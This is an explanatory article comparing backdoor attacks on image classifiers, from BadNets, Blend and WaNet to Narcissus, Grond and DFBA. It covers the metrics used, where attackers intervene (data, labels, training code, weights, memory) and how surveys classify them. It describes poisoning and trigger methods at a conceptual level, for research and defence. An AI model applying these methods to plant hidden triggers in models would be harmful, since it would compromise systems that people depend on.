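# Comparing backdoor attacks on neural networks by realism and stealthiness

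## What a backdoor attack is and what a comparison has to measure

A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives the answer the attacker wants when an input carries a trigger, which is a pattern or property the attacker chose in advance. Some researchers call this a "Trojan attack". Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the attacker usually wants the classifier to assign triggered pictures to a single target class. Researchers have published many such attacks since 2017, often claiming that the new one is more practical or stealthier than earlier ones. Judging those claims requires checking what the reported numbers measure.

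### The BadNets patch

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) provides the standard example. Its simplest version uses MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger is a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the genuine images. The attacker stamps the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gives the copies a false label and adds them to the training set. Training then runs much as usual. To fit both the stamped copies and the genuine images, the network has to treat the trigger as a signal that overrides the shape of the digit.

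Testing takes two passes, one without the trigger and one with it. Each attack in this experiment turned one digit into another, and Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs. On images without the trigger, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over that of an honestly trained network. On stamped images, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. (Later work mostly uses an "all-to-one" design, which sends every class to the same target class. An "all-to-all" design shifts each class to the next one.)

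The same method worked on photographs of US traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. A yellow square made the network label 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

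### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

Three fractions describe an experiment of this kind. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, give formulas that amount to the following:

- Poisoning rate = *P* / (*P* + *B*), where *P* is the number of training examples that the attacker supplied or altered and *B* is the number of untouched ones.
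- Clean accuracy = *C* / *N*, where *N* is the number of test images without the trigger and *C* is how many of them the model labels correctly. Some papers call this benign accuracy.
- Attack success rate (ASR) = *S* / *M*, where *M* is the number of test images with the trigger, drawn from every class except the target class, and *S* is how many of them the model assigns to the target class.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) tests ten attacks under a common protocol, partly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and ten classes of equal size. For BadNets at a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker controls 2,500 training images. A network without a backdoor classified 94.7% of the clean test set correctly, and the backdoored network 94.5%, a difference of 20 images. The target class was aeroplanes,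 which leaves 9,000 test images from the other classes to stamp with the patch. The ASR was 100%, meaning that the network classified all of them as aeroplanes. With only 150 poisoned images, a rate of 0.3%, the ASR was still 100% and clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as without a backdoor.

Including the target class would inflate the success rate. An untouched network would label roughly 947 of the 1,000 stamped aeroplanes as aeroplanes, so counting them would give a success rate of about 9.5% without any attack. The poisoning rate also depends on which images the denominator counts. If the attacker adds 2,500 stamped copies to 50,000 intact images instead of altering 2,500 of the originals, the formula gives 2,500 / 52,500, or 4.8%. Gu and colleagues add copies but state their number as a share of the original set, which would make this 5%. The gap grows with the poisoning rate.

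### Neighbouring attacks

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which also make a network misclassify an altered input. To create an adversarial example, the attacker takes a clean, trained network and, without changing its training, searches for a small perturbation that pushes a particular input over a decision boundary. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a method more similar to a backdoor, the universal adversarial patch, which is a single pattern that fools a clean network on many inputs. The patch is used much like a backdoor trigger, but its design depends on weaknesses the network already has, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose almost any pattern, such as a Post-it note, and make the network respond to it. According to the paper, triggers usually succeed far more often than universal patches, especially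 when the attacker wants one specific wrong answer.

The other related attack is poisoning meant to make a model worse in general. The attacker does corrupt the training data, but the damage shows up on ordinary inputs, so a routine accuracy check can reveal it. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data made the network misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. They expect a validation set to expose such a model before anyone deploys it. A backdoored model passes that check because the validation images do not contain the trigger.

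### Dirty and clean labels

In the BadNets attack, the stamped images have false labels, which is called dirty-label poisoning. For example, a picture of a dog with a yellow square in the corner is labelled "aeroplane" in the training set, and anyone who looks at it will see that the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so the labels are still correct.

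Requiring correct labels makes a simple trigger much less effective. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, put the BadNets patch on 25 CIFAR-10 training images, a poisoning rate of 0.05%. The ASR was 88.12% with false labels and 2.60% with true labels, not far above the 0.44% they recorded for a network with no backdoor. Their explanation is that a bird image with the patch, correctly labelled "bird", still shows wings and a beak, so the network can fit the label from those features without learning the patch. In their experiments, a simple patch with true labels worked only when the attacker poisoned around 70% of the target class. Their own attack, also called Narcissus, optimizes the trigger to act as a strong feature of the target class. It reached an ASR of 97.36% with the same 25 images and true labels.

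Clean-label attacks also make the overall poisoning rate and clean accuracy harder to interpret, because all the poisoned images are in one class. The 25 images are 0.05% of the training set but 0.5% of the bird class. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, a clean-label attack that alters every image in the target class still poisons only 1% of the training set. Zeng and colleagues report clean accuracy on the target class separately because heavy poisoning can reduce it while barely changing the overall average.

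### Fixed and input-dependent triggers

The BadNets patch is a fixed trigger, with the same pixels in the same place on every image. Other triggers are input-dependent, meaning the change to the pixels varies with the image. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) argue in *BppAttack* that using the same pattern on every image makes an attack easier to detect, which is one reason to use input-dependent triggers.

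The boundary between the two categories is not sharp. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) class a trigger as "feature space" if the difference between the triggered image and the original varies from image to image. Taken literally, this definition includes some very simple triggers. The Blend attack overlays a faint copy of one picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, on each image. If *x* is the image, *T* the overlay and *a* its opacity, the triggered image is (1 − *a*)*x* + *aT*, and the difference is *a*(*T* − *x*). This difference depends on *x*, even though the attacker uses the same cartoon every time. Wang and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the pixel change computed for one image should fail to activate the backdoor when the attacker adds it to another. When comparing attacks, stating what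 stays the same across images (the pixels, the overlay, the transformation) is usually more informative than sorting triggers into two categories.

### Ten methods

The ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues tested cover most of the designs that matter for a comparison. BadNets is the patch described above. Blend comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017). WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly, on the theory that people are bad at noticing small geometric distortions. BppAttack reduces the number of distinct colours in the image, which people are also bad at noticing.

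*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, which modify the first two attacks. Both mislabel only some of the triggered training images, which stops the network from relying on the trigger alone. They also use a weaker trigger in training than at test time. DFST, by Cheng and colleagues, uses a generative network to change the style of images, for example to make them look lit by a sunset.

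Narcissus and Grond both optimize their triggers. Grond, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, also adjusts the network during training so that the backdoor does not concentrate in a few prominent neurons. In DFBA ("data-free backdoor attack"), the attacker uses no training data and instead edits a trained network so that a single neuron in each layer except the last carries the backdoor.

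| Method | Trigger | Labels of the triggered training images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small fixed patch | Dirty |
| Blend | One picture faintly overlaid on every image | Dirty |
| WaNet | Slight warping, with the same warp for every image | Dirty |
| BppAttack | Reduced colour depth; pixel changes vary with the image | Dirty |
| Adap-Patch | Faint patches in training, stronger ones at test time | Some dirty, some correct |
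| Adap-Blend | Pieces of a faint overlay in training, the whole overlay at test time | Some dirty, some correct |
| DFST | Style filter; pixel changes vary with the image | Dirty |
| Narcissus | Optimized perturbation, the same for every image | Clean |
| Grond | Optimized perturbation, the same for every image | Clean |
| DFBA | Small fixed patch | None, since the attack uses no training images |

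### Realism and stealthiness

Realism is how plausible it is that an attacker would have the access and resources an attack assumes. Stealthiness is how hard the attack is to notice in the data, in the model or in its behaviour. Chen and colleagues already listed goals for the two separately in 2017. Some of their goals limit the attacker, who does not know the model, cannot see the other training data and can inject only a few examples. Another goal is that the trigger should be hard to spot for people who examine the poisoned images.

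An attack can be stealthy without being realistic, or the reverse. WaNet's distortion is hard to see, but Nguyen and Tran assume the attacker has total control of the training process. Blend needs only a few poisoned examples in someone else's dataset, but its overlay is visible at ordinary strength. Clean labels often cause confusion because they affect both stealthiness and realism. They make poisoned images less conspicuous, and the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the labelling. But a clean-label attack can still require extensive access in other ways, as Grond does by requiring control of training.

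Papers define "stealthy" differently. Guo and colleagues use "stealthiness at test time" to mean unchanged performance on clean inputs. Cheng and colleagues formally define an attack as stealthy if the triggered image still looks like a natural member of its original class. The BadNets patch is stealthy only in the first sense. Tajalli and colleagues reserve the term for an ideal, the difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a benign one under any relevant inspection. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can measure footprints, which are the differences a backdoor leaves in inputs, internal features or weights.

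Nearly every attack paper reports a high ASR with unchanged clean accuracy, but these scores don't measure how realistic or stealthy an attack is. In Tajalli and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, for example, BadNets, DFST and DFBA all reached an ASR of 100%, with clean accuracies of 94.5%, 95.0% and 94.3%. The BadNets attacker only poisoned data, while the DFST attacker controlled training and the DFBA attacker modified the trained network, and a reader could not infer these differences in realism from the scores.

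The two figures capture stealthiness only partly because of how researchers compute them. Clean accuracy is measured on images without the trigger, so it does not show how conspicuous the trigger is or whether the poisoned training images look mislabelled. Both figures also depend only on the labels the network outputs, and networks with very different internal workings can output the same labels. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present, although the network's clean accuracy would have satisfied most buyers.

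The two scores are still useful because they show whether the attack planted a working backdoor. When Tajalli and colleagues ran BppAttack at a poisoning rate of 0.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the ASR was 4.72%. Finding few traces in that network would reveal little about the attack's stealthiness, since the attack had mostly failed.

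## Identifying the stage at which the attacker intervenes

ASR and clean accuracy do not show what access an attacker had, so judging how plausible an attack is first requires establishing what the attacker must change and at what stage of the network's development. Surveys offer several classifications for this purpose, but they often classify the same attack differently, and some of them contradict the assumptions in the original papers.

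### What an attacker can alter at each point

An attacker can first intervene during data collection, by planting examples for someone else to gather. Guo and colleagues describe an attacker who releases poisoned images on the internet as bait. Makers of antivirus software are more directly exposed, because they train malware classifiers partly on files that users submit. Gao and colleagues review an attack of this type by Severi and others that needed to poison only a small fraction of the samples, such as 2%.

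Labelling is a separate step, and often other people do it. An attacker who supplies images but cannot influence the labels is normally limited to clean-label poisoning. One way around this limit exploits the resizing that most training software applies to images. Gao and colleagues show a picture that looks like a sheep at full size but like a wolf once the software shrinks it. A labeller who sees the full-size picture writes "sheep", and the network then trains on a picture of a wolf labelled "sheep". Guo and colleagues point out that the attacker has to know which resizing method the victim uses.

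An attacker can also intervene through the training code, since most teams build on public libraries that they cannot easily audit. The "blind" backdoor of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov alters the code that computes the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. During training, the altered code adds the trigger to copies of the victim's images and raises the loss whenever the network fails to give them the attacker's label. The attacker never sees the images, the network or the result. According to Gao and colleagues, loss code can be tens of thousands of lines long and is hard even for experts to understand.

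An attacker who runs the training has much more control. A dishonest cloud provider can change the examples and their labels, replace the loss function, and choose settings such as the learning rate. The provider also decides which examples go into each batch, the small group of images that the network processes before each update of its weights.

Anyone who distributes a trained network can modify it beforehand. In the "Trojaning attack" of Liu and colleagues, the attacker downloads a published network, reconstructs substitute training images from it because the originals are unavailable, and retrains some of its layers on those images with and without a trigger. Other attackers edit the weights without retraining, as in DFBA, or attach a small extra network. Gao and colleagues note that a user can detect an extra network by checking the architecture against its specification.

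Even a clean network is vulnerable after deployment, because an attacker with access to the machine can alter the weights in memory. Rakin and others worked out that flipping 84 of the 88 million bits in a CIFAR-10 classifier would plant a backdoor. An attacker might flip them with Rowhammer, a technique in which one program disturbs another program's memory on the same machine. Gao and colleagues point out that Rakin and others did not carry out the Rowhammer attack.

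In some attacks, the attacker needs access at two stages. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by Dong and others in which the attacker releases a network that looks harmless and later flips a single bit on the victim's machine to activate the backdoor.

The attacker usually acts once more, by presenting an input with the trigger. This activates the backdoor but does not plant it, so it should not count as the stage of the attack. The attacker does not always need to take this step. Gao and colleagues imagine a self-driving car with a backdoor that responds to red hats, which a pedestrian wearing one could set off by accident.

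### Four classification schemes

Gao and colleagues sort attacks into six "attack surfaces":

- Code poisoning: the attacker tampers with software that the victim uses for training.
- Outsourcing: the victim chooses the architecture, supplies the data and pays a provider to do the training, and the provider plants the backdoor in the process.
- Pretrained: the victim reuses a network that the attacker has already backdoored.
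- Data collection: the victim gathers poisoned examples and trains on them in the normal way.
- Collaborative learning: several parties train a network jointly, and the attacker controls one or more of them.
- Post-deployment: the attacker alters the weights of a network already in use.

These categories partly follow commercial arrangements. A malicious training provider and a malicious publisher of pretrained networks may do exactly the same things during training, but people who download a pretrained network often train it further for their own task, which can weaken the backdoor.

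Guo and colleagues distinguish attackers mainly by whether they run the training. An attacker with "full control" trains the network. Under "partial control", somebody else trains it, and the attacker can interfere with data collection and sometimes with labelling. The level of control also determines what a defender can check. The victim of a full-control attacker can examine only the finished network and its inputs, but under partial control the honest trainer can also inspect the training set. Guo and colleagues leave out joint training and attacks that edit weights or architecture directly. When they review individual methods, they group them by labels ("corrupted-label" is their term for dirty-label) and do not always state the level of control.

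*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, later revised), a survey, divides attacks into poisoning-based and non-poisoning-based. The second group includes attacks that change a network's weights or architecture without training on poisoned examples. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish three injection stages: poisoning the dataset, modifying the model's parameters, and intervening at inference, when the finished network is in use. In their scheme, one attack can belong to several categories.

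The table shows where each survey puts six methods. "Model replacement" is an attack by Bagdasaryan and others on federated learning, the most common form of joint training.

| Method | Gao and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Abbasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Outsourcing and pretrained | Corrupted-label; control not specified | Poisoning-based | Dataset poisoning |
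| Blend | Outsourcing | Corrupted-label; control not specified | Poisoning-based | Dataset poisoning |
| WaNet | Published after the survey | Corrupted-label; control not specified | Poisoning-based | Dataset poisoning |
| Trojaning attack | Pretrained, partly outsourcing | Corrupted-label; full control of the retraining | Poisoning-based | Dataset poisoning |
| Model replacement | Collaborative learning | Outside the survey's scope | Poisoning-based | Parameter modification |
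| Bit flips in memory | Post-deployment | Outside the survey's scope | Non-poisoning-based | Parameter modification |

The last two columns match for the first four methods, but those methods require very different access. The Blend attacker adds images to someone else's dataset, the WaNet attacker runs the training, and the Trojaning attacker retrains and redistributes a finished network. They all use poisoned examples, so the label "poisoning" is accurate, but it doesn't indicate whose training run the attacker needs access to.

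Li and colleagues partly make up for this with a separate list of three scenarios, in which the victim relies on a third party's dataset, training platform or finished model. The attacker's control grows in that order, because a dataset supplier controls only the data, a platform also controls how training proceeds, and a model supplier can change the architecture as well. An attack that works through a dataset also works through a platform or a supplied model, so it is most informative to report the earliest scenario in which an attack succeeds. But not every attacker fits on this scale. An attacker who plants a blind backdoor controls the loss, which a dataset supplier cannot control, yet has no access to the stored dataset.

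Abbasi and colleagues list the Input-Aware attack, in which a generator network produces a different trigger for each image, under both dataset poisoning and inference. The attacker computes the triggers at inference, but the network must already have learned to respond to them. Their inference category also includes universal perturbations that work without access to training. These are not backdoor attacks under the definition that separates backdoors from adversarial examples, because the attacker plants nothing in the network.

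*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses a fifth scheme, which sorts attacks by the component the attacker tampers with: data, model, library, neuron or hardware. It puts BadNets and Blend under data, whereas Gao and colleagues put both under outsourcing. Sorting by component helps a defender decide where to look, but it does not show who could have tampered with the component.

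### Data poisoning and model poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker plants the backdoor only through training examples, while in model poisoning the attacker alters the weights or the updates that produce them. Many attacks do not fit clearly into either category.

The Input-Aware attack trains the network on triggered images with false labels, so Li and colleagues call it poisoning-based. They also observe that the attacker must control the training loss, which they think significantly reduces the threat in real applications. An attacker who only uploads images to a public dataset lacks that control. DFST also requires control of the training loss, and Guo and colleagues say that it suits the full-control setting.

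The blind backdoor is even harder to classify. The network trains on triggered images, but they exist only in memory while the altered code runs, so inspecting the entire dataset would not reveal them. Li and colleagues discuss the attack among poisoning-based methods, while Gao and colleagues place it under code poisoning. Gao and colleagues' choice is more helpful for comparing realism because it identifies what the attacker must have access to.

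An attack can require control of training even if it leaves the loss unchanged. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment on CIFAR-10 with an almost invisible trigger, in which the attacker put 10 poisoned images in every batch of 128. They point out that an attacker who only contributes data does not decide how the trainer fills the batches. The attack therefore requires more control than ordinary data poisoning at the same rate of 7.8%. Shumailov and others planted a backdoor by changing only the order of the training examples. Li and colleagues count this among clean-label poisoning attacks, although no single example is poisoned.

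Federated learning also blurs the distinction. A server sends the current network to many participants, each participant trains it on private data and returns the updated weights, and the server combines these into a new network. A malicious participant can add triggered examples to the private data and then train normally, or can manipulate the returned weights directly. Gao and colleagues call the first method local data poisoning and the second model poisoning. But both methods produce a poisoned update, and the server receives only that update. This helps explain why Li and colleagues discuss model replacement in their chapter on poisoning, while Abbasi and colleagues list it as parameter modification.

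It is safest to reserve "data poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker manipulates only training examples and their labels. If the attacker also needs a special loss or special batches and then delivers the trained network to the victim, it is a supply-chain attack, however many poisoned images it uses.

### A misplaced attack: Blend

Gao and colleagues open their review of outsourcing attacks with BadNets and the 2017 paper that introduced Blend. They write that in both papers the attacker is a third party who "has access to the training data and the model". This description fits BadNets but not the Blend paper, in which Chen and colleagues set out to show that a backdoor attack can succeed without such access.

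Their threat model is explicit. The victim has a training set *D* of *N* examples. The attacker contributes *n* further examples, each with the target class as its label, and the victim trains on the combined set:

*D*′ = *D* ∪ {(*x*₁, *t*), …, (*x*ₙ, *t*)}, with *n* much smaller than *N*.

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the poisoned images and *t* is the target class. The attacker does not know *D*, the network's architecture, or the weights that training will produce, and cannot influence the training. Chen and colleagues have in mind an intruder or a dishonest employee, and they argue that compromising one member of a data-collection team would be enough. They regard an insider who edits the model's parameters directly as a much stronger assumption.

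The experiments follow the same restrictions. Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people from YouTube videos, and made the poisoned examples from a separate set of pictures so that the attacker never used the victim's data. In one test they digitally added purple sunglasses to 57 faces, about 0.01% of the total. The trained network identified over 90% of test faces wearing the sunglasses as the target person. Another attack needed only five poisoned examples, all noisy versions of a single photograph, but its backdoor responded only to images very similar to that photograph.

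Under Gao and colleagues' definitions, the closest category for Chen and colleagues' attack is data collection, where the attacker "cannot control and manipulate the training process or the final model". Gao and colleagues may have hesitated because they describe data-collection attacks as needing no inside access and keeping labels consistent with the images, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacker assigns false labels and may be an insider. These differences are a reason to add labelling to the placement, but they do not give the attacker any control over training.

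Gao and colleagues are right that a malicious training provider could use Blend, since a provider can do everything a data contributor can. But outsourcing is only one setting in which the attack works, and classifying Blend there makes it seem to require more access than it does. This error could also lead readers to skip inspecting the training data, which Gao and colleagues list as a potential countermeasure only for data-collection attacks. The victim in Chen and colleagues' scenario holds the whole training set and could examine it.

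The same survey discusses another attack under outsourcing, although this one can work with less access. Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, tested attackers with several levels of knowledge. The best informed is a malicious cloud provider who knows the training data and the network. The least informed knows neither and only injects examples, if necessary after practising on a substitute network. Even this attacker reached an ASR above 90% by poisoning around 1% of the data, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Classifying the attack by the cloud provider experiment alone would therefore overstate what it requires.

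### Placing an attack by what it requires

A more reliable placement starts from the original paper's threat model and experiments:

1. List everything the attacker changes before the victim uses the network: examples, labels, batches, code, loss, weights, architecture or memory. Ignore the trigger that the attacker presents later.
2. Remove an item only if an experiment shows that the attack works without it. Liao and colleagues provide such an experiment for knowledge of the model and data.
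3. For each remaining item, ask who controls it in the victim's project. If one role covers them all, place the attack there. Otherwise record every point of access the attacker needs.
4. Record what the attacker has to know separately. An attacker who only contributes images may still need to know the victim's resizing method.

The experimental setting can lead readers to the wrong answer at step 1. Chen and colleagues also attacked a pretrained face-recognition network by poisoning the data used to retrain its last layer. This does not make Blend a pretrained-model attack, because the pretrained network was clean and the attacker only added examples.

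Applied to the methods discussed above, the procedure gives these placements:

| Method | What the attacker has to change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Blend | Training images and their labels | Data collection and labelling |
| Blind backdoor | The code that computes the loss | Training code |
| Input-Aware | Training images, labels and the loss | Training |
| WaNet | The training process, as Nguyen and Tran specify the attack | Training |
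| Model replacement | The update that a participant returns | Training, as one participant among many |
| Trojaning attack | The weights of a published network | Distribution of weights |
| Bit flips | Weights in memory | Deployment |

BadNets belongs at an earlier stage than the one Gao and colleagues assign it, because later experiments, including those of Tajalli and colleagues, planted the same patch through poisoned data alone. WaNet stays at the training stage because its inventors assume that the attacker fully controls training. Moving it to data collection would require evidence that the backdoor still forms when the attacker supplies only warped images and someone else trains the network normally.

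## Judging how much access an attack assumes

How realistic an attack is depends on what the attacker can change, what they know, how much effort they need, how many people they could harm, and whether they can present the trigger once the network is in use. Someone who contributes images differs from someone who runs the training in the first four of these. An attack can require little in one respect and a lot in another, so the stage at which the attacker intervenes is not enough to judge how realistic the attack is.

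### The components of realism

Papers usually describe the attacker's knowledge with three terms that also appear in research on adversarial examples. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker knows neither and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. "Grey-box" covers everything in between. These terms fit data poisoning poorly because the victim has not yet trained the network, so there are no weights to know. The attacker might instead benefit from knowing which architecture the victim will choose, how training will proceed, what else is in the dataset or how the software resizes images. Researchers who call such an attack "black-box" should state which of these the attacker doesn't know.

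An attacker who doesn't know the target network's architecture can sometimes compute the trigger on a substitute. Xu and colleagues compute Grond's trigger on one network and use it to backdoor another. On CIFAR-10, a trigger computed on ResNet18, a common image classifier, gave an ASR of 95.31% on VGG16, an older design, compared with 90.10% for a trigger computed on VGG16 itself. On two of the three other architectures, the ResNet18 trigger also did better than one computed on the target architecture. On the third, InceptionNeXt, it reached 91.83%, compared with 96.24% for a trigger computed on InceptionNeXt. After a defender retrained the network on a few clean images, those figures fell to 2.17% and 90.14%. Knowing the architecture may therefore matter mainly for whether a backdoor survives retraining.

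Power is what the attacker can change, such as training examples, labels, the training process or the finished weights. It is separate from knowledge. Anyone who downloads a published network can read all its weights but cannot alter the copies that other people use. The attacker behind a blind backdoor never sees the network but controls the loss used to train it. Power also depends on how much the attacker can change. At a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, the Grond attacker alters half of the target class. Altering a tenth as many images reduced the ASR only from 98.04% to 92.91%.

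Attacks differ in the computing time, skill and preparation they require. A BadNets attacker only has to stamp a patch on some images and relabel them. A Grond attacker first has to train a substitute network. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues train it for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, as long as they train the backdoored network itself. Gao and colleagues describe an attempt by Dumford and others to backdoor a face-recognition system by searching for weights to change. The search needed a great deal of computation, and the ASR was at most about 50%. Computing time and expertise in memory hardware have no common unit, so it is better to report such requirements separately than to add them up.

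The number of possible victims depends on how the attack spreads. Gao and colleagues think code poisoning could affect the most people, and that poisoned public data and pretrained networks also affect many. A dishonest training provider can harm only its customers and the people who use their networks, and an attacker who flips bits in memory affects one running copy of a network. Attacks that spread widely are more dangerous overall but less useful for compromising one particular company, because that company still has to use the poisoned library or dataset.

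### A capability table for six attack surfaces

Gao and colleagues use a table to compare their six attack surfaces by the attacker's access to the architecture, parameters and training data, the attacker's control over the trigger, and the typical ASR. The version below gives their ratings for architecture access and ASR, and summarizes the survey's discussion of the rest.

| Attack surface | Access to the architecture | Data, parameters and trigger | ASR |
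|---|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | Black-box | No access to the training data and no knowledge of the model | High |
| Outsourcing | White-box | Full access to the data and the model; free choice of trigger | Very high |
| Pretrained | Grey-box | Control of the published network but not of the victim's further training; usually some knowledge of the victim's task and a little data for it; trigger usually optimized | Medium |
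| Data collection | Grey-box | Control of some training examples but not of the training process or the final model | Medium |
| Collaborative learning | White-box | Control of the data and updates of one or more participants | High |
| Post-deployment | White-box | Access to the weights of the network in use; trigger usually optimized | Medium |

The "white-box" rating for collaborative learning makes sense because the server sends the current network to every participant. The ratings for outsourcing are also consistent with each other, since an attacker who controls everything should succeed most often.

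Other rows combine attacks with very different requirements. The data collection row is rated "grey-box", but it includes the attack that hides a wolf in a picture of a sheep, which requires no knowledge of the training data or the model. It also includes an attack by Turner and others that makes correctly labelled images harder to learn from, so that the network relies on the trigger instead. According to Gao and colleagues, this attack requires full knowledge of the architecture and the training procedure.

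The "medium" ASR for data collection is also hard to interpret. Some attacks in that row do not meet the definition of a backdoor, because they use no trigger and only make the network misclassify a few test images that the attacker selected in advance. One succeeded about 60% of the time on a ten-class task, but that figure is a poor guide to how often an attacker who contributes triggered images could succeed. Gao and colleagues put dirty-label attacks such as BadNets under outsourcing, so the much higher success rates of these attacks do not raise the rating for data collection. Yet in Tajalli and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch reached an ASR of 100% through poisoned data alone.

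### "Easiest" and "weakest"

Gao and colleagues call outsourcing attacks the "easiest to perform" because the attacker has full access to the training data and the model and controls the training process. This is true for a provider, which already has that access and can choose any trigger, poison as many images as necessary and add a term to the loss that helps the backdoor escape known defences. For anyone else, the hard part is becoming the provider or breaking into its systems, which Gao and colleagues leave out of their assessment.

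The survey applies a different standard to post-deployment attacks, which it calls "non-trivial" because the attacker must first intrude into the system or flip bits in memory. It counts the difficulty of gaining access against these attacks but not against outsourcing attacks. If it counted that difficulty for both, outsourcing would no longer be clearly the easiest. If it counted it for neither, post-deployment attacks would look easier, although finding the right weights to change would still take work. "Easiest" fairly describes a dishonest provider's position, but it does not show that such attacks are the most likely.

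Gao and colleagues also write that code poisoning has the "weakest attack assumption", since the attacker observes neither the training data nor the architecture. This assessment is based only on what the attacker knows and leaves out what the attacker can change. To plant a blind backdoor, an attacker has to get altered code into software that the victim runs. Someone who poisons a dataset by contributing images doesn't need write access to that software.

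Even if we compare only what the attacker needs to know, code poisoning does not clearly assume the least. Like the code poisoning attacker, the attacker in Chen and colleagues' Blend paper does not know the training data or the architecture.

### Comparing lists of powers

A numerical score can't settle which attack assumes more access, because the ranking depends on how each required power is weighted. If each power counts for one point, BadNets gets two, for altering images and labels, and the blind backdoor gets one, for altering the loss code. The blind backdoor then appears to assume less, but only because this scoring treats write access to someone's software as no greater a power than write access to a few labels. Other weights would reverse the order, and none of the experiments shows which weights are right.

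Comparing lists avoids the problem. For each attack, write down every power the attacker needs. Attack *A* assumes less than attack *B* only if *B*'s list contains everything on *A*'s list and something more. If *R*(*A*) is the set of powers that *A* requires, the condition is

*R*(*A*) ⊂ *R*(*B*), with *R*(*A*) ≠ *R*(*B*).

Attacks with identical lists assume the same access. If each list contains something the other lacks, neither attack assumes strictly more access than the other, so a comparison should not rank them.

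The test works because everyone who has the powers on *B*'s list also has those on *A*'s, so at least as many people could attempt *A*, however rare or common each power is. When the lists only partly overlap, the conclusion depends on how many people hold each power, which is usually unknown.

A list of an attacker's powers must include any that come with the others, even if the attack does not use them. For example, an attacker who runs the training can also change the examples, the labels and the loss. Leaving these out could make the attack seem to require less access than it assumes.

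By this test, neither BadNets nor the blind backdoor assumes more access than the other, because a data contributor cannot change the loss code and the code's author cannot change the stored dataset. A training provider can do both, so outsourcing assumes more access than either. Gao and colleagues call outsourcing the easiest attack surface, although it requires more access than the one they call weakest. The two labels are consistent because additional powers usually make an attack easier to carry out.

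### The ten methods

An appendix to Tajalli and colleagues' study lists the access each of their ten attacks needs. Five only poison training data, four also control the training process, and DFBA modifies a trained network.

An attack's family in Tajalli and colleagues' classification does not determine how much access it requires. Narcissus and Grond are both in the "clean-label" family, but only Grond requires control of training. WaNet and BppAttack also require control of training, but they are not in the "supply-chain" family, which contains only DFST and DFBA. The table applies the containment test to the recorded access.

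| Methods | Required powers | Assume less than |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | Alter training images | All the others except DFBA |
| BadNets, Blend, Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend | Alter training images and their labels | WaNet, BppAttack, DFST, Grond |
| DFBA | Edit the weights of a trained network | WaNet, BppAttack, DFST, Grond |
| WaNet, BppAttack, DFST, Grond | Control the training, including the images, the labels and the resulting weights | None of the ten |

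The ten methods make 45 pairs. By this test, one attack assumes more access than the other in 28 pairs, and the two assume equal access in 12. The test cannot order the remaining five, which pair DFBA with each of the data-poisoning attacks. A DFBA attacker needs no access to the training set but has to change a finished network, which a data contributor cannot do.

DFBA edits weights directly, but it ranks below the four training attacks because someone who trains and delivers a network can also edit its weights before delivery, while someone who obtains a finished network may be unable to retrain it on the original data. Xu and colleagues explicitly give Grond's attacker access to the weights. For WaNet, BppAttack and DFST, the ordering holds as long as the attacker also delivers the finished network.

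A more detailed list of requirements can change the result. Xu and colleagues use a substitute network to compute the trigger, which they describe as similar to the procedure in Narcissus. If the ability to train such a network counts as a requirement, Narcissus needs something that BadNets does not, while BadNets still needs false labels. Narcissus is then no longer ordered relative to BadNets or the other three dirty-label attacks, and the number of ordered pairs falls to 24.

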